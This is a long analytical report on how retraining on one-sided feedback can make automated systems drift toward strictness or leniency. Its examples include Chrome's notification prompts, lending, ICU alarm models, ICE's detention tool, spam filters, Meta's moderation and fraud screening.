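Chrome used past denials to decide when to show the quiet prompt. It kept lists of websites whose requests users denied unusually often, about 500 sites for desktops and 2,000 for Android. It also switched a user to quiet prompts on all websites after three denials in a row within 28 days. Someone who accepts three notification requests in ten and denies the rest has a 34% chance of denying the first three, so the rule could easily apply to people who wanted some notifications.

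Responses to the quiet prompt are not a fair test of whether a website has improved. In an early trial, the quiet designs that Chrome later adopted cut grants by 79% on desktops and 89% on Android. If Chrome had judged a listed site by its grants under the quiet prompt, the site would have looked much less popular than it was and might never have left the list.

Bilogrevic and colleagues solved this by continuing to show the ordinary prompt to a random 30% of users on each listed site. Chrome calculated the site's denial rate from this group alone and removed the site from the list if the rate stayed low enough for a period such as 28 days. Even the least-visited listed sites would produce about 300 decisions this way, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly five percentage points. Bilogrevic and colleagues describe no similar check for people whom the three-denial rule had switched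 to quiet prompts, although those users could switch back in the settings.

Chrome has since replaced the three-denial rule. *Don’t Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that predicts whether a user will grant a request for notifications or location. Its inputs include how often the user granted, denied, dismissed or ignored ordinary prompts over the past 28 days, and whether they had just clicked or typed something on the page. It does not use the user's responses to quiet prompts. Chrome uses the network only if the user has seen at least four ordinary prompts in those 28 days.

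That minimum has the useful side effect of preventing quieting from becoming permanent. Suppose a user denies four ordinary prompts in one week and the network then makes all their prompts quiet. After about a month, the four denials are too old to count, so Chrome has to show ordinary prompts again before it can use the network. The user's answers to those prompts can show whether their wishes have changed. Harbach and colleagues give a different reason for the minimum, which is to leave people alone if they see few prompts anyway.

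In a survey of 13,100 Chrome users, 84% found the quieting at least moderately helpful, but 51% had not noticed the quiet prompt, so the fact that they didn't grant the request is weak evidence of what they wanted. Harbach and colleagues report that the network had a precision above 99% when they checked it afterwards. If that means users granted fewer than 1% of the requests it had quieted, the quiet design may account for much of that precision. Even if 5% of those users would have granted an ordinary prompt, a 79% reduction in grants would leave only about 1% who granted the quiet one.

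## What happened when models were revised in lending, medicine and immigration detention

Most evidence about repeated model updates comes from outside permission systems. Researchers have simulated successive revisions of lending and hospital models, and US immigration records cover 19 versions of a tool that officers used every day.

### A lender that starts too strict

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that a bank's own repayment records can fail to correct a lending policy that starts out too strict. The bank in the paper has selective labels, since it sees repayments only from people it lends to. The pay-offs are the same as in the problem Wei solved, so the bank should lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above *c*.

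The proof concerns updates that never approve a loan for anyone the previous rule would have refused. A bank that starts too strict and makes only such updates can't reach the best rule, because the best rule accepts some people the starting rule refuses. Kilbertus and colleagues also allow each update a small chance of accepting someone new. If that chance is 0.1% per update, the bank has at least a 90% chance of still using a wrong rule after 100 updates.

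Some common learning methods, such as gradient-boosted trees, can behave this way because they change a rule only when it makes mistakes on the training data. If a bank is so strict that it lends only to people who repay, its records contain no mistakes, so the rule doesn't change, however many good applicants it refuses.

Logistic regression can extrapolate from accepted applicants to refused ones, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to it. But when Kilbertus and colleagues repeatedly retrained a logistic regression on invented applicants, it also got stuck. In one simulation, two separate ranges of scores contained people worth lending to, but the bank settled on a cut-off that excluded the entire lower range.

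Extrapolation can also fail in the other direction. In another experiment, a new bank knows its applicants' credit scores but not how likely people with each score are to repay. It needs borrowers to repay at least 70% of its loans. The bank first lends to everyone above a cut-off score, then fits a logistic regression to the results and uses it to choose customers. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting lending rule was almost worthless, however much data the bank had collected. Lower cut-offs could lead to a nearly optimal rule.

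The worthless rules accepted white and black applicants at about the same rate, which happens when a rule accepts almost everyone or almost no one. Accepting almost everyone seems more likely here, because people with high scores rarely default and the model had few defaults to learn from. The harshness of the first rule may therefore have made the second one lenient.

Kilbertus and colleagues measured profit, not error rates, so their results don't show how many good applicants the bank wrongly refused at each stage. Their longest test used criminal records from Florida, and the decision was whether to release someone on parole. Fixed-threshold rules started slightly ahead of rules that released some doubtful cases at random, but had fallen behind in total benefit by the 100th of 200 updates.

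### Groups that never enter the data

In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) study what happens to the people such a lender refuses. They say a system censors applicants with certain features if, without outside intervention, it refuses them at every future update and so never observes an outcome for any of them. The refusals may be correct, since all of these applicants might have defaulted.

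In the main experiment, 15% of simulated applicants belonged to one group. Chien and colleagues limited that group's examples in the first training set to people who had defaulted. They then ran a logistic regression through 12 periods with 100 new applicants in each, and refused applicants could apply again. In every period, the model approved anyone with an estimated chance of repayment above 50% and was then refitted with the new outcomes added to its data. The table gives averages over ten runs.

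| | Biased first data | Representative first data |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in the affected group | 0% | 58.6% |
| Approval rate among all applicants | 24.2% | 33.8% |
| AUC in the lender's own data | 0.795 | 0.779 |
| AUC among all applicants | 0.671 | 0.777 |

AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. Going by its own data, the lender with the biased model would think it was doing slightly better than the other lender. Chien and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven other kinds of simulated population. Across all eight, the lender with biased data approved at most 2.7% of the affected group, while the lender with representative data approved between 33.5% and 65.5%.

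Chien and colleagues created the bias deliberately, and the group's approval rate was close to zero from the start. Their main experiment therefore shows that retraining failed to remove an error, but not that it caused one. Valdrighi and colleagues proved in 2026 that retraining can make such an error much worse, although only in an example they built as a worst case.

Another of Chien and colleagues' simulations comes closer to conservative drift. The lender tightened its approval rule once, in the first period, as a bank might in a recession. Every later model refused the whole group. The lender's overall approval rate stayed close to that of a lender that never tightened its rule, so a manager who watched only that figure would have missed the change.

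Errors in the records can also start the process. Suppose 70 out of 100 similar applicants would repay, but the records wrongly list 40% of those repayments as defaults. Only 42 then appear to have repaid, so a model with a 50% threshold refuses all 100.

### False alarms that come true

A hospital learns whether each of its patients lives or dies, so a model that predicts death has no missing labels. (Diagnoses, however, can be missing. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how doctors can keep missing the same patients, because studies of diagnosed cases shape what doctors look for.) But the labels can still be misleading if clinicians act on the model's alarms.

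Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, explain how a false alarm in intensive care can become a positive label:

1. The model predicts death for a patient who would survive with treatment.
2. The clinicians trust the prediction and give the patient palliative care, such as painkillers, instead of treatment.
3. The patient dies.
4. The hospital records a death, so the false alarm looks like a correct prediction.
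5. At the next update, the model learns that patients like this one die, and it raises alarms about slightly healthier patients too.

A missed death doesn't distort the record in the same way. If the model wrongly predicts survival for a patient who will die even with treatment, the clinicians treat the patient, the patient dies and the death is recorded correctly. In this setting, the model's errors can therefore only push it toward more alarms.

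Adam and colleagues simulated the process with about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, where roughly 10% of the patients died. Whenever the model raised an alarm about a survivor, they changed that patient's label to a death before the next update. The first model had a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it raised alarms about a fifth of survivors. After every update, they reset the threshold to bring the rate back to 20% in the accumulated data, but the true rate, measured on patients whose labels they had not changed, kept rising.

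A simplified example shows why resetting the threshold doesn't help. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients a year, of whom 100 would die whatever the clinicians did. In the first year, the model raises false alarms about 180 of the other 900, and all 180 die. The hospital now has 720 recorded survivors. To raise alarms about 20% of them, it has to lower the threshold enough to flag another 144 patients. The next year, the model raises false alarms about 180 + 144 = 324 of the 900, or 36%.

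| Year | False positive rate the hospital aims for | True false positive rate | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 280 |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 424 |
| 3 | 20% | 49% | 539 |
| 4 | 20% | 59% | 631 |

The example assumes that the model keeps ranking patients in the same order, that the hospital resets the threshold using only the latest year's records, and that every false alarm kills the patient. A real hospital would notice that deaths had nearly tripled in the first year. Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst-case analysis for much the same reason.

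A slower version would be harder to notice, especially for a hospital that relied on AUC. When Adam and colleagues used logistic regression, false alarms increased but the AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order.

The false positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated clinicians followed the model only 50% to 90% of the time. Keeping older data also helped. Refitting the model on only the past year's data, which earlier researchers had recommended for keeping up with changes in hospital records, was one of the worst methods because it discarded the labels from before deployment. In one comparison, a model that stopped learning in 1997 outperformed one that Adam and colleagues updated every year with the altered labels. Yearly updates were clearly better when the labels had not been altered.

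### What makes the errors grow faster

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied the same process in more detail in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They use "error amplification" to mean a model's decline after it is updated on data corrupted by its own errors. In their definition, each false alarm becomes a positive label with probability *p*. They set *p* to 1 in most of their experiments, which represents a system that acts without any human check.

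Researchers trained models on the Boston records from 1996 to 1998 and updated them every year until 2019. The starting threshold strongly affected the later models. The threshold with the best initial F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a 9% rate scored slightly lower at first, but from about 2002 it led to better models on average.

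More powerful models could also decline faster. When the initial false positive rate was 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much more than logistic regression because it could fit the wrong labels more closely. Model size made no clear difference when the initial rate was 10%.

Human disagreement helped more than the reduction in errors would suggest. When a model raises false alarms about 20% of survivors and clinicians reject half of those alarms at random, about as many wrong labels enter the data at the first update as when the false positive rate is 10% and clinicians follow every alarm. But the first model declined considerably less, because the clinicians corrected errors at all levels of risk, whereas changing the threshold removes only the errors closest to it. Similarly, Ou found that random questions did at least as well as questions inside the ask band.

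### Alarms that prevent the outcome

Correct alarms can also distort the data used to train the next model. When an alarm helps save a patient, the hospital records that someone with clear signs of danger survived, so the next model may learn that those signs are less dangerous than they are.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients in New York and Boston. For the retraining experiment, they divided the Boston records into ten periods and, after each period, retrained a model that predicts death. They set the model's threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

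The clearest change was in specificity, the share of survivors about whom the model correctly raises no alarm. When one in 20 correct alarms prevented a death, specificity after one retraining was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for a model whose alarms had no effect, so the model raised false alarms about 73% of survivors instead of 56%. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.48 instead of 0.60. When half of the correct alarms prevented a death, the average fell to 0.41. Most of the decline happened in the first one or two rounds, and performance was fairly stable afterwards.

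The model raised more alarms after learning from patients who had survived because Vaid and colleagues required it to catch 90% of recorded deaths. Retraining had made the models worse at distinguishing patients, so they could meet that target only by raising alarms about more of them. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, and with a fixed threshold they would probably have raised fewer alarms. The same damaged labels could therefore make a system stricter or more lenient, depending on how its designers set the threshold.

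The size of the decline may also depend on an assumption about neglect. In the simulation, 1% of the patients correctly classified as safe die because clinicians pay them less attention. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would die without the model. The model flags 90 of them, so preventing one in 20 of those deaths changes 4.5 labels on average. With a specificity of 0.44, the model correctly classifies 396 survivors as safe. Neglect kills about four of them, so it changes almost as many labels as successful alarms do.

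These neglected patients all had low risk scores, so a model has to raise many more alarms to catch deaths like theirs. Before any retraining, the prevented deaths alone would lower the share of recorded deaths that the model catches from 90% to 89.5%, and adding the deaths from neglect would lower it to about 86%. Some of the lost specificity may therefore come from the assumed neglect.

The damage can spread to models that predict other outcomes. In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that warns of kidney injury, which can be fatal. When one in 20 of its correct alarms prevented the injury, 18 of the 1,074 deaths disappeared from the records. A new model trained on those records to predict death had a specificity of 0.58 instead of 0.63, even though no earlier model had predicted death.

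All of these medical results come from simulations. The patients' records are real, but the researchers chose how often clinicians followed the alarms and what happened when they did.

### A detention tool and its officers

In 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide which immigrants to detain. It rated each person's danger to public safety and risk of flight, and recommended detention or release. The Obama administration intended it to make officers less punitive. Officers could object to a recommendation in writing, and supervisors could override it.

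*The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. For every case, the records include whether officers disagreed with the tool, so missing answers can't explain why it became stricter.

| | Disagreement with low security-risk ratings | Disagreement with high security-risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.3, in use after the 2012 election | 32.6% | 17.8% |
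| Version 6.3, in use before the 2016 election | 20.3% | 1.7% |

Officers objected to low ratings much more often than to high ones, so anyone who wanted fewer objections had a reason to raise the ratings. In January 2014, ICE announced changes that it hoped would reduce overrides. The revised tool gave more weight to criminal records, and fewer people received a low security-risk rating.

A larger revision in February 2015 suspended release for several groups, including many people who, according to Koulish and Calvo, were clearly no security risk. Community ties and a stable home, which had counted as signs that someone would not flee, became largely irrelevant, while how recently the person had entered the country mattered more. But minor traffic offences, such as driving without a licence, no longer raised a person's rating.

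ICE staff made these revisions by hand, not through automatic retraining. The February 2015 version followed new enforcement priorities that President Obama had announced three months earlier, so it is explained by a change in stated policy rather than conservative drift. The January 2014 revision is closer to conservative drift because one of its aims was to bring the tool into line with what officers were already deciding, although people still chose to make the tool stricter.

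Officers' rate of disagreement also changed while the tool stayed the same. In the year after the 2012 election, they went from disagreeing with 30% of version 2.3's recommendations to just over 15%. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers may have adjusted to the tool. Under version 6.3, disagreement rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. Disagreement with low-risk ratings roughly doubled within two days of the officers' union endorsing Donald Trump. A model retrained on officers' responses from those days would have become stricter for reasons that had little to do with the people it was rating.

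Koulish and Calvo tried to separate officers' attitudes from changes in their cases. Under version 6.3, disagreement was 18.6 percentage points higher for low ratings than for high ones. They attribute 8.7 points to measured differences, such as flight risk and caseloads, and the other 9.9 to a punitive bias among officers. But the 9.9 points cover everything the measured differences don't explain, including any relevant facts that officers knew but that were missing from the data.

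The study also does not measure whether the tool's ratings were correct. Users disagreed less with the later version than with the earlier one, but they and the tool may have agreed on the wrong decisions.

### Whether more answers would help

More data would not solve all of these problems:

| Field | Evidence | What makes the model too strict | Would more answers help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Proofs and simulations | The lender never sees how refused applicants would have behaved | Yes, if they come from people it would normally refuse |
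| Medicine | Simulations | Clinicians' responses to alarms change the outcomes | Not if the same alarms influence the new outcomes |
| Immigration detention | Records from deployment | Staff revise the tool to match officers who favour detention | Not if they come from the same officers |

A coding agent could have the same problem as the medical models if its permission prompts included the classifier's own warnings. Suppose a user would normally approve 70% of package installations, but refuses half of those because of the warnings. The approval rate falls to 35%. In the earlier package example, two denials in the first two answers trigger a permanent block, and the chance of this rises from 9% to 42%. Denials caused by the classifier's warnings would then count as evidence that the warnings were right.

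Revising a coding agent's reviewer to agree more with its users would probably make it more lenient in most cases, because users approve the great majority of prompts. At ICE, revising the tool to reduce officers' objections made it stricter, because officers objected mostly to low-risk ratings.

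## Spam filtering and content moderation

Email users complain mostly about one kind of error, much as ICE officers objected mostly to one kind of recommendation. They notice spam in the inbox and can report it with a click, but they seldom search the spam folder for good messages. As *Deterministic Apple Tasting* points out, users can't confirm that a message was spam if they never see it. A spam filter therefore gets plenty of feedback on the spam it lets through and very little on the good messages it blocks. In the package example, the same imbalance made the classifier too strict.

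### How a filter learns to block good mail

Sculley's *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) examined how standard learning methods perform when users never check the mail a filter marks as spam. Methods that learn only from their mistakes, such as the perceptron, can perform very poorly without feedback on that mail.

For example, suppose a perceptron spam filter gives every word a weight, starting at 0, and delivers a message if the weights of its words add up to 0 or more. When the filter delivers spam and the user reports it, the filter lowers the weight of each word in the message by 1. It would raise the weights after blocking a good message, but it gets no feedback on the messages it blocks, so its weights can only fall.

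A margin-based learner also adjusts its weights after correct decisions that were too close. In this example, it raises the weights by 1 whenever it delivers a good message with a score below 2. Suppose a real bill contains the words "invoice" and "attached", a piece of spam contains those two words and "free", and the two kinds of message take turns arriving:

| Message | Perceptron | Margin-based learner |
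|---|---|---|
| Bill | 0, delivered | 0, delivered |
| Spam | 0, delivered and reported | 2, delivered and reported |
| Bill | −2, blocked | 0, delivered |
| Spam | −3, blocked | 1, delivered and reported |
| Bill | −2, blocked | 0, delivered |
| Spam | −3, blocked | 0, delivered and reported |
| Bill | −2, blocked | 0, delivered |
| Spam | −3, blocked | −1, blocked |

After a single report, the perceptron blocks every later bill. The margin-based learner delivers two more pieces of spam than the perceptron, but it ends up treating both kinds of message correctly.

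Under Helmbold and colleagues' apple-tasting method, a spam filter would deliver some suspected spam at random to see what the user does with it. Sculley found that this may request more labels than necessary, and that an active-learning method, which chooses the messages whose labels it requests, could be much more effective in practice. Sculley was somewhat surprised to find that unmodified margin-based learners could also be much more effective.

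A margin doesn't guarantee success, though. If the spam in the example had arrived before the first bill, both filters would have blocked every bill from then on. The margin-based learner did better only because it had already delivered a good message containing the same words.

### Why designers lean toward delivering

Designers of deployed spam filters usually choose thresholds that favour delivery. Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006) explain that users worry much more about losing good mail than about receiving spam, so most filters operate at a very low false-positive rate. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, reports that Gmail's designers accepted a false-negative rate of 0.1% to reduce the false-positive rate to 0.05%. Someone who receives 20 good messages a day would then lose about four a year to the spam folder.

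This was a deliberate choice about which error matters more, and that depends on the task. For account recovery, Bursztein recommends the opposite balance, because letting a hacker in is much worse than turning away the real owner.

Besides moving the threshold, designers can protect good mail by changing how a filter is trained. Yih and colleagues trained filters to perform well at low false-positive rates. One method gave good messages more weight than spam. Another first identified the messages that matter at those rates, then trained only on them. At the same low false-positive rate, the improved filters missed up to 20% less spam with logistic regression and up to 40% less with Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats each word as separate evidence.

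Users may not look in the spam folder. *Heckerthoughts* (2023), a memoir by the inventor of Microsoft's spam filter, recalls that the company's leaders thought it too onerous to ask users to maintain a junk-mail folder, so they asked users to identify good and junk senders instead. The filter, which Microsoft released in 2002, typically made one false block for hundreds of correct decisions. Its inventor still spends at least an hour a month going through junk mail and blames the "one-size-fits-all" filter. A list of good senders protects their future mail, but not similar mail from strangers.

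Gmail's false-positive rate describes a single moment, so it can't show whether the filter had been growing stricter. Sculley's work shows that one-sided feedback can seriously harm a learning filter, but it doesn't establish how often this happened in commercial email.

### The moderation pipeline

Social platforms can get feedback on both kinds of error. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which a classifier removes or leaves up the clear cases and defers posts with doubtful scores to human reviewers. A post may stay up or down while it waits for review, and the reviewer can reverse that provisional decision.

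Reviewers see only a tiny share of all posts. Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Even if each reviewer could judge 10,000 posts a month, they would cover only one in 400.

The reviewers' decisions also train the classifiers. Lykouris and Weng quote a 2022 statement by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. So Meta has the learning loop that published accounts of coding agents do not describe. Reviewers may also judge posts that users report and removals that users appeal, in addition to the posts that the classifier selects.

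| Source of answers | Posts it covers | Errors it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's review queue | Posts with doubtful scores | Both kinds, but only among those posts |
| Appeals | Removed posts whose authors object | False blocks |
| User reports | Visible posts that someone objects to | False allows |

A harmful post that stays up may have thousands of viewers who could report it, while a removed post usually has only one author who could appeal. Suppose one viewer in a thousand reports a harmful post, and one author in 20 appeals a wrongful removal. A harmful post with 1,000 views has a 63% chance of at least one report, but a wrongly removed post has a 5% chance of an appeal. If the platform retrains on these corrections, it will learn more often from harmful posts it missed than from wrongful removals, and will tend to become stricter. For posts that hardly anyone sees, it will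 tend to become more lenient, because a harmful post with three views has only a 0.3% chance of being reported.

### Why appeals can't replace a random sample

Appeals provide evidence about false blocks that the review queue alone would miss. But users have to notice the removal, know how to appeal and care enough to do it, and they differ in all three.

Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 500 posts by news organisations and 500 by ordinary users. If news organisations appeal 20% of their removals and ordinary users appeal 1% of theirs, reviewers will see 100 wrongly removed posts by news organisations and five by ordinary users. A classifier retrained on the successful appeals may learn to keep news posts up but continue to remove similar posts by ordinary users.

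Inverse-probability weighting could correct this if the platform knew how often each group appeals wrongful removals. The weighting would count each news appeal five times and each ordinary user's appeal 100 times. The platform can calculate how often each group appeals removals in general, but it can't calculate the rates for wrongful removals without knowing which unappealed removals were wrongful. Weighting also can't account for removals that can't be appealed. Meta, for example, lets people appeal its decisions "unless there are extreme safety concerns", according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

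The success rate of appeals is also a poor measure of the classifier's error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 removals are wrong, an error rate of 10%. If a quarter of the wrongly treated authors appeal, and 5% of the others do, reviewers receive 70 appeals, of which 25, or 36%, should succeed. If the platform then makes appealing easier and half of the authors in each group appeal, the success rate falls to 10%, even though the classifier makes the same errors as before.

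A random sample of removed posts would avoid these problems because the platform, not the author, would decide which removals to check. The platform would also need to sample posts that stayed up to find any it had wrongly allowed.

### Learning from a crowded review queue

Lykouris and Weng studied how a platform could learn from its reviewers when they can't review everything. In their model, the classifier knows only a post's type, such as text or video. Each post has a cost for every period it stays up, positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is harmless. Reviewers can determine a post's true cost. Without a review, the best policy is to remove posts of any type with a positive average cost and keep the rest.

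Reviewing a post is worthwhile if it could reveal that the policy for its type is wrong for that post. For each type, the expected saving per period from reviewing a post is the average harm per post from keeping them all or the average benefit lost per post from removing them all, whichever is smaller. Multiplying this saving by the number of periods in which people would view the post gives the value of an immediate review.

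This calculation shows a weakness in the usual ask band, which selects posts whose average cost is near zero. Suppose half of the posts of one type cost 0.1 and the other half cost −0.1. Their average cost is zero, so they fall in the band, but each review saves an average of only 0.05 per period. In another type, one post in five costs 5 and the rest cost −3. The average is −1.4, so the platform would keep them all and might not ask for a review. But each review would save an average of 1 per period, because one in five would catch a post that costs 5.

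The platform also has to consider how long posts will wait for review. If one post arrives every period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average, sending them every post makes the queue grow indefinitely. Eventually, people have stopped viewing a post by the time it is reviewed. Lykouris and Weng's basic algorithm therefore sends a post to reviewers only if the value of a review is high enough compared with the number of similar posts already waiting.

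The analysis so far assumes that the algorithm is given the average harm caused by each type of post. If it has to learn this from human reviews, a common approach is to estimate the value of a review optimistically. This normally leads the system to try unfamiliar options, but Lykouris and Weng prove that it can fail here.

In their example, half of all text posts are harmful, but 95% of videos are. A text review saves 0.5 per period and a video review could save at most 1, but text posts attract views for 96 times as long, so reviewing one still appears 48 times as valuable. The algorithm allows a much longer queue of text posts, and reviewers always take the next post from the longest queue. Videos start arriving only after the text queue has built up, so reviewers almost certainly never judge one.

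With no information about videos, the algorithm leaves them all up, although 95% are harmful. Lykouris and Weng note that a system that removed unfamiliar posts by default would have the opposite problem. If 95% of the videos were harmless, it would remove them all without ever detecting the mistake. Both systems lack the same information, so the default alone determines whether they are too lenient or too strict.

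Their solution is a second queue for posts that the algorithm selects for review in order to learn. For each type of post, the algorithm calculates a range of plausible average costs, which narrows as reviews accumulate. If the range extends far enough on both sides of zero, the algorithm can't determine whether it should usually keep or remove posts of that type, so it puts the next one in the learning queue. Reviewers judge that post before any others, but the queue can hold only one post at a time, so learning can't take up all their time.

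In the video example, about 140 reviews would be enough to show that most videos are harmful, even after a million periods. Lykouris and Weng prove that the number of posts admitted for learning grows at most with the logarithm of time, so going from a million periods to a trillion would only double the limit. In their simulations, the algorithm also performed better than the version that used optimism alone.

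These guarantees assume that the harmfulness of each type stays the same. On a real platform, users may invent new slang to evade a filter, or an old symbol may acquire a new meaning. The algorithm could take a long time to detect such a change if it was already confident about that type of post. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right, so it cannot correct their mistakes.

### A cartoon that Meta kept removing

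The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, describes such a mistake. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of three police officers beating someone. The drawing resembled the official crest of the national police and did not break any of Meta's rules.

Meta removed the post 16 months later, when it had three views and no user reports. By then, the same image was in one of Meta's Media Matching Service banks. These banks store digital fingerprints of images that reviewers have selected, and Meta can automatically remove any post that matches. To prevent mistakes, two reviewers normally had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank.

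Meta also removed other users' posts of the same cartoon. Of the 215 removals that users appealed, reviewers reversed 210 (98%). However, a reviewer rejected the Colombian user's appeal, saying the cartoon broke a different rule. The image stayed in the bank throughout these appeals.

Meta had plenty of feedback, but successful appeals restored only the individual posts and did not change the bank entry that was causing the removals. The package classifier would have done better. Even if it had counted the two reviewers' original verdicts as denials, its estimate after all 215 appeals would have been about 0.96, high enough to allow the cartoon automatically.

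Meta had an alarm for banked images with many successful appeals, and it went off around the time of the Colombian removal. When the Board contacted Meta a month later, the company had still not reviewed the entry. It then restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts. Meta did not let the Board disclose how many posts it had removed, so the public can't work out from the 215 appeals what share of affected users objected.

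The cartoon is an example of a copied mistake. No classifier generalised from it to other images, and no retraining made the system stricter. But such mistakes can accumulate. Suppose reviewers add 10,000 images to a bank every month and are wrong about one in a thousand. If nobody removes the wrong entries, the bank will contain 120 of them after a year. False blocks will probably increase even if users' posts and Meta's rules stay the same, so the system would drift toward conservative behaviour without any learning algorithm.

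The Board recommended that Meta review a bank entry when appeals frequently succeed, with a time limit for removing any image that turns out to be harmless. It also asked Meta to publish error rates for its banks. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes the company's response, which included early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find patterns in wrongful removals.

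### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025, Meta deliberately made its moderation more lenient. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations. For less serious violations, Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting. It would also require much more confidence before removing any content. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off and acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

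In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that 10–20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. It was then removing millions of items a day. Meta audited its automated systems, switched off some that made too many mistakes and raised the thresholds of others. By the end of March, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta put the reduction at more than 75%.

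Later that year, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that, worldwide, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported a steady rate of mistakes for the last quarter of 2025, except very briefly, when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. By the middle of 2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

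A fall in the number of mistakes doesn't necessarily mean that the classifiers have improved. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation based in Lebanon, argues that Meta is making fewer mistakes because it is looking for fewer violations. As a rough illustration, suppose 85% of US removals were correct before the change and 91% afterwards. Of every 1,000 earlier removals, 150 would have been mistakes, and a 75% reduction would leave about 38. Those would make up 9% of the new total, so Meta would now be removing only about 420 posts. It would be making 112 fewer mistaken removals, but also removing about 470 fewer harmful posts.

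Meta's main measure of what its filters miss is prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content. Prevalence changed little for most categories in early 2025, but for violent and graphic content on Facebook it rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of this rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes. It gave the same explanation for a further rise in the second quarter, then took measures to limit the increase.

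By the second quarter of 2026, the figure was 0.20–0.21%, about three times the level before the change. The higher thresholds may account for only some of the increase. Retraining in the third quarter of 2025 changed how Meta's reviewers labelled the samples used to measure prevalence, and Meta attributed the latest increase to real-world events. Meta also found that better tools could reduce harmful content in some areas. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, after Meta used large language models to close gaps in enforcement.

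Meta became more lenient in January 2025 because it deliberately changed its threshold. It is harder to determine whether its earlier strictness had developed through learning. Meta said its systems had grown "increasingly complex" over time, which could have produced more false blocks without anyone intending it. But the same would have happened if managers had kept adding filters. The published error rates begin with the December 2024 estimate, so they show that many removals were wrong but not whether the share of wrongful removals had been rising.

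The new policy also changes the evidence Meta's classifiers can learn from. Meta reported fewer appeals and fewer restored posts in early 2025, as expected when it removes less. It also now relies more on user reports for less serious violations. The classifiers may therefore receive fewer corrections of false blocks, and false allows may account for a larger share of the corrections they do receive. This could make later versions stricter again.

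In some cases, Meta now uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models classify them as harmless with high confidence. This could have a similar effect. As in the example of 10,000 actions, taking out the easy cases raises the share of violations in the queue, so a classifier that relied on that raw share would start removing more posts.

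## Fraud screening

Payment companies also hear mainly about the fraudulent payments their classifiers let through, because cardholders usually find these on their statements and dispute them. A shopper whose genuine payment is blocked may switch to another card or give up, and the company never learns that the block was a mistake.

### What a company learns from each payment

| Payment | What the company learns | When |
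|---|---|---|
| Approved and fraudulent | The cardholder disputes it and the shop has to return the money (a chargeback) | Usually weeks later |
| Approved and genuine | Nothing, so the company eventually counts it as genuine | After a waiting period |
| Approved, then checked by an analyst | The cardholder confirms or denies making it | Soon after the check |
| Blocked | Nothing | Never |

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat, 2018), a talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, describes waiting 60 days for disputes to arrive before using payments as training data. If nobody notices a fraud in that time, it enters the data as a genuine payment.

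Insurance has the opposite gap. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) notes that an insurer observes fraud only in the claims it investigates. Insurers have no equivalent of the cardholder who disputes a fraudulent charge, so their uncorrected errors are more likely to be false allows.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a card-payment system in which hand-written rules first block the most obvious frauds. A classifier then scores the remaining payments, and analysts phone the holders of the riskiest cards. In the experiments, analysts could check 100 cards a day. This limit prevents the system from requesting more and more checks, although it can still choose the wrong cards. Payments blocked by the rules never enter the classifier's training data.

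The classifier therefore has two sources of labels. Analysts provide recent labels, but only for the riskiest cards. Labels based on disputes cover nearly all approved payments but arrive late. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a separate model on each source and averaged the two scores. In tests on more than 75 million online payments, the daily alerts included more real frauds with this method than with a single model trained on all the labels. In the single model, the analysts' labels had little influence because the delayed labels far outnumbered them.

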